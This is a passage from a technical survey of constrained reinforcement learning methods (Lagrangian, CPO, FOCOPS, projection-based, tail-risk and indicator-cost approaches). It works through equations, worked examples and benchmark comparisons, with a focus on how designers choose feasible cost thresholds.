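where $a_0$ is a constant and $\lambda_0$ is the weight on reward. With one constraint and $a_0$ = 0, z = 0 gives reward and cost equal weights of 0.5, while z = 3 gives cost a weight of 0.95 and reward 0.05. No weight can exceed 1, however long the violation lasts. In the same experiment, the normalised multipliers and the critic's errors stayed bounded, and training remained stable.

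The collapse may be less likely in PPO-Lagrangian, since dividing by 1 + λ also makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. But limiting the size of the updates does not make the threshold attainable. The agent still touched the ground, and any agent with an infeasible threshold ends up giving almost all the weight to cost. Roy and colleagues note that normalisation leaves the agent little room to improve at the main task while it is still searching for a feasible policy.

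An agent in this state is effectively training to minimise cost alone. If its learning has remained stable, the designer can use its cost to choose a new threshold instead of doing a separate cost-minimising run, with the same risk that the estimate of the minimum cost is too high. The designer should also reset λ before training again, or the agent will spend much of the new run under the old penalty while λ falls.

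## Trust-region and policy-space methods

Lagrangian methods raise the penalty on cost only after the agent has exceeded the threshold, d. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, predicts the cost of a new policy before adopting it and rejects updates whose predicted cost is above d. Later methods compute the update differently, or limit the tail of the cost distribution instead of its mean. Like Lagrangian methods, CPO and these later methods enforce whatever d the designer supplies without testing whether it is sensible.

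### Predicting the cost of the next policy

Let $\pi_k$ be the current policy and $A_c(s,a)$ its cost advantage, as in PPO-Lagrangian. The discounted cost return of any other policy π is exactly

$$J_c(\pi) = J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi,\ a\sim\pi}\left[A_c(s,a)\right].$$

This formula needs the states that π would visit, but the agent has data only on the states that $\pi_k$ visited. CPO uses those states instead and requires

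$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\ a\sim\pi}\left[A_c(s,a)\right] \le d.$$

The left side is the *surrogate* cost. In the slow, fast and sprint example it is exact, because there is only one state. Suppose the agent goes slow half the time and fast half the time, for a cost return of 30. The cost advantage is then 0.2 for going fast and −0.2 for going slow. For a new policy that goes fast with probability p and slow otherwise, the surrogate is 30 + 100(0.4p − 0.2) = 10 + 40p, which is the true cost return.

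With several states, the surrogate omits the combined effect of two changes. Suppose a robot enters a side room with probability 0.5 and, once inside, has a 0.5 chance of a collision that costs 1. Ignoring discounting, its expected cost is 0.25. If an update raises both probabilities to 0.6, the true cost is 0.36 but the surrogate is 0.35, because it applies the old collision rate to the extra visits and the new rate only to the original number of visits. The error is the product of the two changes, so it is tiny for small updates. Raising both probabilities to 0.51 instead gives an error of 0.0001.

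CPO therefore also limits how far the policy can move in one update. It keeps the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of action probabilities differ, at or below a small δ. The policies within this limit form the *trust region*. With δ = 0.01, the agent in the example can raise p from 0.5 to about 0.57 in one update and needs about six updates to reach 7/8, the best policy for d = 45.

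### The worst-case bound

Achiam and colleagues prove that a policy which solves this update problem satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and $\epsilon_c$ = 0.1, the added term is about 140. If each step costs between 0 and 1, no policy can have a discounted cost return above 100, so at these settings the bound excludes nothing. The experiments in the paper use γ = 0.995, for which the same $\epsilon_c$ gives an added term of about 563 and the maximum possible cost is 200.

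The bound explains why small updates help: the added term shrinks with δ, although dividing δ by four only halves it. It also shows that violations don't accumulate from one update to the next, because each update applies the same limit d. But $\epsilon_c$ isn't known in advance, and the proof assumes exact advantages and an exact solution to each update, both of which a program can only approximate.

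Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that in theory keeps the cost from ever exceeding d if the initial policy is feasible. It adds a safety margin to the surrogate cost, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. With the numbers above, the margin is 1,400 times that square root. An agent whose cost is 5 below the threshold could then move by a KL divergence of at most 0.000013, even if the surrogate cost did not rise. This is almost 800 times smaller than δ = 0.01. CPO gives up the strict guarantee to allow larger steps.

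### Computing the update, and recovering from violations

For a neural network with parameters θ, CPO replaces the update problem with a simpler one. Let x be the change in θ, g and b the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The program solves

$$\max_x\ g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) - d + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\, x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

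With one cost, the solution is $x = H^{-1}(g - \lambda b)/\eta$, where η sets the step length and λ is the weight on cost. H is too large to invert, so the program approximates $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}b$. It then shortens the step until the surrogate constraint holds on the sampled data.

CPO therefore has a multiplier too, but it recalculates λ from scratch at every update, so λ cannot build up during a long violation and the designer does not have to choose a step size for it. Multiplying all costs and d by ten also multiplies $J_c(\pi_k) - d$ and b by ten, so the constraint allows the same changes x. The units of cost can still affect how well the critic learns.

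CPO depends heavily on that critic, because a critic that underestimates cost lets unsafe updates through. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) counters this bias by adding a cost, based on a memory of unsafe states, to the surrogate.

Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the surrogate constraint. In the example, let d be 25 while the agent still goes fast half the time at a cost of 30. It would have to lower p to 0.375, but the trust region ends at about 0.43. CPO then ignores reward and takes the largest step that reduces cost:

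$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

This brings the cost down to about 27, and the next update can meet the threshold. With d = 5, which no policy can meet, the agent would take recovery steps until it always went slow, and would never return to the task. A long series of recovery steps is therefore a useful warning, but the cause could be either an infeasible threshold or a poor cost estimate.

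Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots. Some earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower strip, and others collected apples while avoiding bombs. The cost thresholds ranged from 0.1 to 10. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the threshold in every task, while a Lagrangian baseline with the same trust region often overshot or undershot it. On the circle task, the baseline's cost jumped when a four-legged robot learned to run after about 350 iterations, because the Lagrange multiplier λ could not rise fast enough.

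In four of the five tasks, CPO limited the cost plus a term based on the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, to leave a margin for error. The threshold of 10 for two of the robots applied to this larger total, so anyone who reuses it for the cost alone is setting a looser limit.

### FOCOPS

Zhang and colleagues argue that CPO's approximations often produce infeasible updates, and that recovering from these updates wastes samples. Their algorithm, First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS), needs only ordinary gradients and has two steps.

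The first step solves the update problem as if the policy could assign any probabilities it liked in each state, without the limits of a neural network. The solution is a target policy,

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(a \mid s)}{Z(s)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{\tau}\right),$$

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1, λ is the weight on cost (ν in the paper), and a smaller τ favours the best actions more strongly. Take the earlier example of driving close past an obstacle, with $A_r$ = 2 and $A_c$ = 1.5, and let τ be 1.5. Before division by Z(s), this action becomes 40% more likely with λ = 1 and 31% less likely with λ = 1.7.

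The second step projects the target π* onto the network by adjusting θ with gradient descent to reduce the KL divergence between the network's policy and π*. It leaves out states where the policy has already moved too far.

Calculating the best λ and τ exactly is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues fix τ and update λ with the same rule as PPO-Lagrangian. In principle, FOCOPS is therefore also sensitive to the scale of the costs. In their tests, removing the cap on λ reduced performance by only 0.3% on average, and values of τ other than the best reduced it by 7.4%.

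The experiments compared four algorithms on six robots with speed limits, using ten random seeds each and thresholds based on half the speed of an unconstrained agent. Each table cell gives the reward and then the discounted cost.

| Robot | Threshold | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103.12 | 1,291 / 98.78 | 1,586 / 107.82 | 1,406 / 100.25 | 1,830 / 102.75 |
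| HalfCheetah | 151.99 | 1,141 / 151.53 | 1,622 / 164.93 | 1,471 / 150.05 | 1,612 / 152.36 |
| Hopper | 82.75 | 1,434 / 81.29 | 750 / 87.57 | 1,167 / 80.39 | 1,953 / 81.84 |
| Humanoid | 20.14 | 471 / 18.89 | 4,062 / 19.23 | 3,953 / 15.83 | 4,530 / 18.63 |
| Swimmer | 24.52 | 29.7 / 24.72 | 21.2 / 28.57 | 20.3 / 23.88 | 31.9 / 25.29 |
| Walker2d | 81.89 | 2,074 / 81.70 | 1,153 / 80.79 | 1,040 / 78.12 | 2,486 / 81.27 |

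FOCOPS earned the most reward on every robot except HalfCheetah, where TRPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more but exceeded the cost threshold by 8.5%. FOCOPS exceeded the threshold by 0.2% on HalfCheetah, which is less than the measurement uncertainty, and by 3.1% on Swimmer. On Humanoid, FOCOPS earned 15% more reward than CPO, and both stayed within the threshold.

CPO was the only algorithm whose mean cost was within all six thresholds. On Humanoid, its mean cost was 21% below the threshold, which may partly explain its lower reward. All the violations in the table are far smaller than the worst-case bound allows, so these final costs are better evidence than the bound of how the methods behave.

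### Improving first and projecting afterwards

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) also splits the update into two steps, but they differ from those in FOCOPS. The method first takes a trust-region step to increase reward, without regard to cost. If the resulting policy violates the surrogate constraint, the method then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint. Distance can be measured by KL divergence or by the change in the parameters, and which works better can depend on the task.

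This avoids CPO's problem of having no feasible update. In the formulation given in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), the trust region limits only the reward step, so the projection can go as far as it needs to. However, the update problem still uses a linear approximation of cost, so it can have a solution even when the threshold is infeasible. For d = 5 in the running example, extending the approximation far enough would give an apparent solution that no real policy matches.

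*CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) keeps the order of improvement and projection but optimises without the linear and quadratic approximations, and derives bounds that it shows are tighter than CPO's. Other variants change the trust region itself. C-TRPO reshapes it to contain only safe policies, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) targets hard constraints.

### Scaling the correction by the cost gradient

A Lagrangian method responds to a constraint violation of 10 in the same way whether a small change to the policy would remove it or only a large one would. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) accounts for this difference with constraint-sensitive policy optimisation, a method that builds on PPO-Lagrangian.

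In a linear approximation, the shortest parameter change that removes a violation v has length v/‖b‖, where b is again the gradient of the surrogate cost. For v = 10, the length is 5 if ‖b‖ is 2 and only 1 if ‖b‖ is 10. While the agent is violating the constraint, the method replaces λ with

$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{v}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the violation that the correction aims to remove. With α = 1, the extra weight is 2.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. It disappears when the cost returns to d, so it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

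Changing the units of cost does not affect the size of this correction, because v and b change by the same factor. But λ grows in proportion to the raw violation, so that part of the update still has the scale problem of Lagrangian methods.

Belouadah and colleagues compared their method with eleven others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and a cost threshold of 25. The table shows two of the tasks, one with a speed limit and one in which a simple robot called Point navigates to goals.

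| Method | Humanoid return | Humanoid cost | Point return | Point cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint-sensitive | 6,497 | 18.0 | 23.79 | 23.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6,415 | 25.5 | 21.78 | 22.0 |
| CPO | 6,213 | 18.3 | 22.58 | 26.9 |
| Projection-based CPO | 4,706 | 14.7 | 19.82 | 27.1 |
| FOCOPS | 5,296 | 26.7 | 15.56 | 30.8 |

On all four navigation tasks, the new method had the highest return of any method within the cost threshold, but often by a small margin. On the Point task, its confidence interval overlaps with that of the runner-up, APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method with a return of 23.12. The comparison also counts any mean cost above 25 as a failure, so it excludes PPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid for exceeding the threshold by 0.49, which is less than its margin of error. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, while the constraint-sensitive method had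 a return of only 2,008 at a cost of 15.5.

FOCOPS did much worse than PPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid here, but Zhang and colleagues found the opposite by a factor of almost ten. The two studies use different cost functions, thresholds and code, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general. Designers would have to repeat the comparison on their own task.

The correction behaved as intended. On Humanoid, the agent returned to safety after an average of 2.3 training epochs where the cost gradient was small, and 6.2 where it was large and the method was more cautious. But the designer has to choose α, which requires some knowledge of the costs. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.85 for walking robots, where they expected sudden large violations, and 0.3 for navigation.

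They also propose setting α automatically to the violation divided by d, capped at 1. With d = 25, a cost of 30 gives α = 0.2, and any cost of 50 or more gives α = 1. The seriousness of a violation is therefore judged relative to d. If the designer sets d to 1 by mistake, even a cost of 2 triggers the strongest correction.

Penalty methods have a related problem. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) give the agent a bonus for staying below the threshold, which turns smoothly into a penalty above it. They prove that the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained one if the penalty factor is at least the optimal multiplier. Choosing the factor therefore requires a bound on that multiplier, which depends on the Slater gap.

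### Limiting the tail of the cost distribution

The methods so far limit the mean cost, which allows some episodes to go far over the threshold. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability that an episode's total cost C exceeds d:

$$\Pr(C > d) \le \varepsilon.$$

One way to keep the probability of exceeding d at or below ε is to assign a cost of 1 to each episode whose total cost exceeds d and run CPO with a threshold of ε. At ε = 0.02, a policy at the threshold exceeds d in only about one episode in 50, so the estimates are noisy. Limiting the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the mean cost of the worst 2% of episodes, relies on equally little data.

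Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the tail of any distribution from its mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\Pr(C \ge \mu + x) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + x^2} \quad \text{for } x > 0.$$

Setting x = d − μ shows that the exceedance probability is at most ε if

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}-1}\ \le\ d.$$

At ε = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the threshold must be at least seven standard deviations above the mean. Every episode with a cost contributes to the estimates of μ and σ, so the constraint is more stable than one that depends on rare episodes.

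To choose d, the designer now has to know how much costs vary as well as their average, because a threshold that is loose for the mean may be infeasible for the tail. If the workshop robot spends 60 seconds near people on a quarter of its runs and 20 on the rest, its cost has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 17. This policy satisfies the Cantelli constraint only if d is at least 151, although the robot never spends more than 60 seconds near people. Going around the benches on every run always costs 20, so that policy satisfies the constraint at d = 20.

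The algorithm, Canary, adapts CPO to this constraint. CPO needs a cost that adds up step by step, and the variance does not have this form. Canary therefore keeps a running total y of past costs and assigns each step, with cost c, the value c² + 2yc. These values sum to C², the square of the total cost, when costs are undiscounted. For example, two steps that cost 1 each get values of 1 and 3, which sum to 4 = 2². If no policy in the trust region brings the mean within d, Canary reduces the mean. If the mean can be within d but the Cantelli constraint still fails, Canary reduces the violation of that constraint. It optimizes reward only when an update can satisfy both.

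Tangri and Calliess extend CPO's worst-case bound to Canary, with the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)². Their experiments use undiscounted costs, so γ is 1 and the bound is infinite.

The experiments used three tasks, with ε = 0.02 and 30 seeds. EcoAnt is a walking robot with a limited battery, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy tiles. A run counts as safe if, on average, at most 2% of episodes exceed the threshold during the second half of training.

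| Task and threshold | Method | Episodes over threshold | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt, 150 | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CPO, charging 1 per exceedance | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| | CPO with CVaR | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal, 100 | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CPO, charging 1 per exceedance | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| | CPO with CVaR | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake, 5.5 | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
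| | CPO, charging 1 per exceedance | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| | CPO with CVaR | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary had the lowest exceedance rate on every task, although CPO with CVaR had as many safe runs on PointGoal. However, Canary earned only about 6% as much reward as unconstrained PPO on both EcoAnt and PointGoal, where PPO earned 1,321 and 69 respectively.

A less cautious formula might underestimate the tail of the cost distribution. On EcoAnt, the threshold was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean cost. If costs were normally distributed, about one episode in a billion would exceed it, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

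The figure of 6.1 is also below the seven that the Cantelli constraint requires. Tangri and Calliess report that every run on EcoAnt and PointGoal ended with this constraint unmet, though most runs met the original 2% limit. This may explain part of the lost reward, since Canary ignores reward whenever it cannot satisfy the constraint within the trust region. A designer who monitored only the Cantelli constraint could conclude that d was infeasible and raise it, even though the agent already met the original limit.

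## Indicator costs and thresholds stated as rates

A designer who doesn't know how large costs will be can define each cost by whether a behaviour occurs. Roy and colleagues, who worked on video game characters at Ubisoft, restrict every cost to an *indicator*, which is 1 at a step where the agent shows a named behaviour and 0 otherwise. The threshold is then the maximum share of steps on which the agent may show that behaviour, for example 1% of steps in lava. They argue that this removes the need for a preliminary run like the one Zhang and colleagues used to set their speed limits.

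Safety Gym's costs were already indicators. Roy and colleagues add division by episode length and write every requirement on the agent's behaviour as an indicator, including those unrelated to safety.

### Turning a total into a rate

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the agent shows the behaviour at step t. The expected value of an indicator is the probability that it equals 1, so the discounted cost return is

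$$J_c(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t p_t .$$

Let $Z = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t$, the largest value this sum can take. Multiplying and dividing by Z gives

$$J_c(\pi) = Z \sum_{t=0}^{T} \frac{\gamma^t}{Z}\, p_t .$$

The weights $\gamma^t/Z$ add up to 1, so the sum on the right is itself a probability. It is the chance of finding the behaviour at a step drawn at random from the agent's *visitation distribution*, which is the occupancy measure divided by Z and favours early steps. Dividing both sides of $J_c(\pi) \le d$ by Z turns the constraint into

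$$\Pr(\text{behaviour}) \le \tilde d, \qquad \tilde d = \frac{d}{Z}.$$

For a 1,000-step episode with γ = 0.99, Z is almost exactly 100, so a discounted threshold of 2 is a rate of 2%. Without discounting, Z is the number of steps.

Rates also make it easy to require a behaviour instead of limiting it. "Look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away from the marker at most 10% of the time", with the indicator I replaced by 1 − I. Roy and colleagues prefer this to changing the sign of a cost, because an agent that receives a bonus at every step may delay the end of the episode, while one that receives a penalty may rush to end it.

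### What the program measures

The program takes the plain average of the indicator over a batch of recent steps instead of computing the discounted probability, so every step counts equally. If the workshop robot spends 20 of its 1,000 seconds near people, its batch average is 2% whenever those seconds occur, while its discounted rate depends on their timing. The plain average is closer to what most designers mean by "2% of the time", but the derivation doesn't strictly apply to it. The critics that guide the policy still discount future costs, with γ = 0.9 in the smaller of the two test environments, so costs more than a few dozen steps ahead have little effect on them.

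The two measures also differ when episodes vary in length. Suppose an agent spends 10 steps in lava and reaches its goal at step 100. Its batch average is 10%. If it then wandered on safe ground for another 900 steps before finishing, the average would drop to 1%, although it had spent the same number of steps in lava. The discounted total would not fall. The policy update gives the agent no direct incentive to prolong episodes, since the critics predict total cost, but a slow agent can still pass a test that a faster one fails after the same number of steps in lava.

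### Searching for penalty weights

Roy and colleagues first tried to obtain the same behaviour with fixed penalties, to show what the constraints replace. The agent had to cross a walled arena to a goal whose position changed every episode. They tested seven penalty weights per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent with each combination for 3 million steps.

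| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a marker 90% of the time | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did the task well |
| The same, and avoid lava 99% of the time | 49 | Two met both and did the task well |
| The same, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time | 343 | None met all three and did the task well |

The two successful pairs of weights were (0.1, 2) and (0.25, 1). Nothing about the task would have suggested either pair. The largest search used about a billion steps of experience and found nothing usable.

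This is good evidence that suitable penalties become much harder to find by hand as requirements accumulate, but weaker evidence that no suitable weights exist for three requirements. Seven values spread over a hundredfold range leave wide gaps, and the agents trained for 3 million steps, while the constrained agents that later handled five requirements trained for 10 million. Roy and colleagues also acknowledge that expert knowledge or a smarter search would reduce some of the tuning work.

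### Five constraints at once

The constrained agents used SAC with Lagrange multipliers that were normalised to keep them bounded. The table shows the thresholds for the arena and for OpenWorld, a larger environment.

| Behaviour | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Marker out of view | at most 10% | at most 10% |
| Off the ground | at most 40% | at most 40% |
| In lava | at most 1% | at most 0.1% |
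| Above the speed limit | at most 1% | not used |
| Energy below the minimum | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| Goal reached | at least 99% | at least 80% |

With one constraint at a time, the agents learned to reach the goal and respect the limit within 3 million steps. The limit on jumping hardly slowed them, while the limit on lava made the task much harder.

With all five behavioural constraints and no requirement to reach the goal, the agents met every threshold but failed the task. The project page by Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) reports that in most episodes the agent stood still. An agent that stands still doesn't speed, jump or enter lava, and it can recharge its battery. The page gives two reasons why agents got stuck doing this. Some constraints work against each other, since the agent has to jump to cross lava but may not jump too often. The agent also tended to forget one constraint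 while learning another, so it never stayed feasible long enough to explore the task.

The remedy was to make the task a constraint as well. A *success constraint* requires the agent to reach its goal in 99% of episodes, so standing still is no longer feasible. With this addition, the agents eventually satisfied everything and completed the task. However, arrival at the goal is a rare signal early in training, whereas the main reward also pays a little for every bit of progress. Roy and colleagues therefore let the success constraint lend its multiplier to the main reward, whose weight becomes

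$$\tilde\lambda_0 = \max(\lambda_0,\ \lambda_{\text{success}}).$$

Suppose the agent keeps falling into lava and missing the goal, so the multipliers for lava and success both rise to 0.45. Normalisation might leave the reward a weight of only 0.02. The formula raises that weight to 0.45, so the agent learns from the progress reward while it still violates the constraints. Once the agent succeeds often enough, $\lambda_{\text{success}}$ falls and the reward returns to its ordinary weight. Roy and colleagues call this a *bootstrap constraint*. Their agents learned fastest with it, and it also worked when they replaced SAC with TD3.

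Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) had already stated success as a constraint in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*. They put a lower bound on the reward and used λ to set the balance between reward and cost. To choose such a bound, a designer needs to know what returns are possible, whereas a success rate always lies between 0 and 1.

The unit of the success constraint matters when reimplementing it, because the published pseudocode averages all indicators over steps. If the success indicator were 1 only on arrival, an agent that always arrived after 100 steps would score 1%, far below the required 99%. The program has to average success over episodes instead, or set the indicator to 1 at every step of a successful episode.

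OpenWorld has hills, buildings and jump-pads, and is roughly 30,000 times the size of the agent. With four behavioural constraints and the bootstrap constraint, the agent learned to do the task within the limits, but took up to 50 million steps. In a summary for Ubisoft, Roy and colleagues say that they left the settings of the Lagrangian part unchanged, but the paper lists different settings for the two environments. In the arena, the multipliers had a step size of 0.03 and changed every 2,000 steps. In OpenWorld, they had a step size of 0.00005 and changed at every step, so knowing the scale of the thresholds had not removed all the tuning.

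Stating the threshold as a rate limits the violation, which can never exceed 1, but does not even out violations between tasks. In the benchmark of Ji and colleagues, the largest violation by an unconstrained agent would still be about 120 times the smallest when both are expressed as rates, so the step size for λ may still need tuning for each task.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) uses indicator costs with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several outputs sampled for the same query instead of using a critic. GRPO standardises rewards within each group, which interferes with the multipliers, so the method standardises the reward and each cost separately before weighting them.

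### Which rates are attainable

The upper limit of 1 on a rate is the old ceiling $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in different units. An indicator has $c_{\max} = 1$, and for long episodes Z is close to 1/(1 − γ), so dividing by Z turns the ceiling into 1. The ceiling still gives neither end of the achievable cost range. The workshop robot's three routes have rates of 6%, 2% and 0%. A threshold of 10% is slack, and 1% would be infeasible if the firm closed the outside corridor, though both look reasonable as percentages.

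Roy and colleagues write that the meaning of the threshold is clear, assuming that the constraint is binding and that the algorithm finds a feasible policy. A designer learns whether both assumptions hold from the achievable range. Stating thresholds as rates therefore avoids the calibration run needed to set their scale, but the designer still needs to know the range. Roy and colleagues' comparison included an unconstrained agent, which violated all five limits in the arena, so none of the five thresholds was slack.

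Constraints that can each be satisfied alone may also be impossible to satisfy together. Brodeur gives an example in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, from an internship at Ubisoft where he applied the method to vehicles that had to follow a path at a target speed. An indicator for "not exactly at the target speed" would equal 1 at practically every step, so its constraint would be impossible to satisfy. He therefore used one indicator for driving above the target and another for driving below it. A vehicle is always doing one or the other, so the two rates add up to 100%, and any pair of thresholds that adds up to less is infeasible.

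A designer can do this check by hand whenever at least one of a set of behaviours has to occur, but most conflicts depend on the environment. Suppose every route in the arena takes 100 steps, and on 50 of those steps the agent is either in lava or jumping over it. The two rates then total at least 50%, but the thresholds of 1% and 40% allow a total of only 41%. The agent could meet either limit alone, but it can't meet both and still reach the goal unless it waits on solid ground for about 22 extra steps, which lowers both rates without making the crossing safer.

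The designer can estimate the lowest attainable lava rate by training an agent to minimise it, subject to the limit on jumping and the required success rate, though the agent may miss a better policy. The success requirement is essential because otherwise the agent can achieve a lava rate of 0% by standing still. The success threshold itself needs the same check. Roy and colleagues required 99% in the arena but only 80% in OpenWorld, and they could not have determined from the definition of a rate which of these an agent could reach.

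### What an indicator leaves out

A threshold of 1% permits 10 violating steps in a 1,000-step episode, whether they are grazes or crashes. A graze can also receive a higher total cost than a more serious crash, because a ten-step graze has a cost of 10 and a one-step crash has a cost of 1. If a crash ends the episode after 200 steps, the episode's violation rate is 0.5%, so a robot could crash in every episode and stay within the 1% threshold.

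For events like a crash, the designer should count episodes instead of steps, as the success constraint does, and allow a crash in, for example, at most one episode in a thousand. Using separate indicators for light and heavy contact, each with its own threshold, also prevents crashes from being counted together with grazes. Giving a crash a higher cost is less satisfactory because the average cost is then no longer a frequency, and the designer must again set a threshold on an unfamiliar scale.

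A rate threshold, like any limit on an average, can also hide a few very bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) therefore also check the CVaR of the worst 10% of episodes in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, and call a policy tail-safe if this figure is within the threshold. A designer can calculate it from the same evaluation episodes.

Some requirements don't fit an indicator. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), which trains legged robots, uses indicators for regions a robot should avoid at every step, but limits the average speed of a foot while it touches the ground. A foot may always slip a little on a slippery surface, so an indicator constraint against any slipping could be impossible to satisfy. The threshold is a speed, and choosing it also takes some knowledge of the robot.

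In *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Roy (2024) concedes that indicators can't conveniently capture every aspect of behaviour, and that training takes longer because the multipliers have to adapt. He still recommends constraints as the default, since the extra training saves several rounds of redesigning the reward. He also expects constraints to reduce the risk that agents exploit a badly specified objective, because designers have to spell out what they want.

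Brodeur's vehicles show the limits of that last argument. A few hours into training, they turned round and drove away from their destination at the target speed. They still satisfied every constraint, because the path indicator measured only sideways distance from the path. Brodeur added an indicator for progress along the path, and the vehicles learned the intended behaviour in about 20 hours. One new indicator is easier to write than a new set of weights, which supports Roy's case about redesign. But someone had to watch the vehicles to notice the problem, since all the measured rates were within their thresholds.

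### Estimating a rare behaviour

The arena program estimates rates from the last 2,000 steps. An agent with a lava rate of 1% averages 20 lava steps in that window, and if steps were independent, the count would typically vary by about 4 or 5. OpenWorld uses 5,000 steps and a threshold of 0.1%, so an agent at the limit averages 5 lava steps per batch. But real violations come in clusters. If each fall into lava lasts ten steps, an agent at the limit falls in once every two batches on average. About 60% of batches then contain no lava, and most of the others show at least twice the permitted rate.

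The multiplier partly averages out this noise because it adds up violations over many batches, but only if its step size is small, which also makes it respond slowly to real changes. Roy and colleagues explain that collecting a larger batch requires either holding the policy fixed, which wastes experience, or including steps from older policies, which made the multipliers overshoot in preliminary tests. They compromised by updating the arena policy every 200 steps, so each batch of 2,000 steps mixes data from about ten versions of the policy.

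Tangri and Calliess find that the error in their constraint estimate depends on the kind of cost. If nearly every episode incurs some cost, as with energy consumption, the estimate's relative variance shrinks in proportion to the number of episodes, however strict the permitted probability of a violation. A designer could therefore constrain a common precursor instead of a rare violation, such as coming within a metre of a person instead of hitting one. But to set the threshold for the precursor, the designer would also need to find out how often it leads to a collision.

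Rare violations also give the cost critic little to learn from. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replay extreme samples more often during training. With indicator costs, this oversampling should be limited to the data that train the policy and critics, because a violation rate estimated from a batch with extra violations would be too high. *BCPPO* (2026) trains several cost critics and adds a penalty where their predictions disagree, which makes the agent more cautious about actions with little data.

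Checking a finished policy takes far more data than one training batch. If a designer observes n independent steps without a violation, the true violation rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a limit of 0.1% therefore takes 3,000 steps without a violation, and a limit of 0.001% takes 300,000. Both numbers are higher if violations are clustered. Success rates also need large samples. Roy and colleagues evaluated each agent on 10 episodes at a time, and an agent that reaches its goal 90% of the time will succeed in all 10 on about a third of such tests. Their curves are more reliable than a single test because they average five agents and many evaluations, but a designer who has trained one agent would need several hundred episodes to confirm a 99% success rate.

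Roy's thesis distinguishes rules that tolerate exceptions, such as being on time, from absolute rules, such as not killing. A 1% threshold suits a rule about lateness. For killing, any positive rate is too high, and no finite number of episodes without a killing can confirm that the rate is zero.

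## Policies trained for many thresholds at once

The methods described so far train an agent for one threshold, d. If d is infeasible or slack, or if the safety requirement changes, the designer must retrain the agent. A *threshold-conditioned policy* takes both d and the state as inputs. The designer trains it over a set of thresholds, runs it at several values of d to see how much reward each one allows, and then chooses a value.

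The slow, fast and sprint example shows why this can work. The best policy for d = 20 goes fast a quarter of the time and slow otherwise, and the best policy for d = 40 goes fast three quarters of the time. A network that has learned both could interpolate between them and go fast half the time for d = 30, which is correct. Extending the same line down to d = 5 gives a probability of −1/8, because no policy can meet that threshold. But a network's outputs are always valid probabilities, so it would return a policy for d = 5 without indicating that the threshold can't be met.

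### Constraint-conditioned policy optimisation

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces CCPO, a method that trains one policy for an interval of thresholds while collecting data at only a few of them. Intended uses include a self-driving car that needs a different threshold on an empty highway than in a crowded city.

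1. Several agents, each with its own threshold, collect experience in a simulator. In the main experiments the thresholds are 20, 40 and 60.
2. The program trains critics that predict the reward and cost returns of an action under any threshold. Each prediction is a product of two learned vectors,

$$Q(s,a \mid d) = \psi(s,a)^\top z(d),$$

where ψ describes the state and action and z describes the effect of the threshold. Since z depends only on d, whatever the program learns about thresholds in one state carries over to the others.

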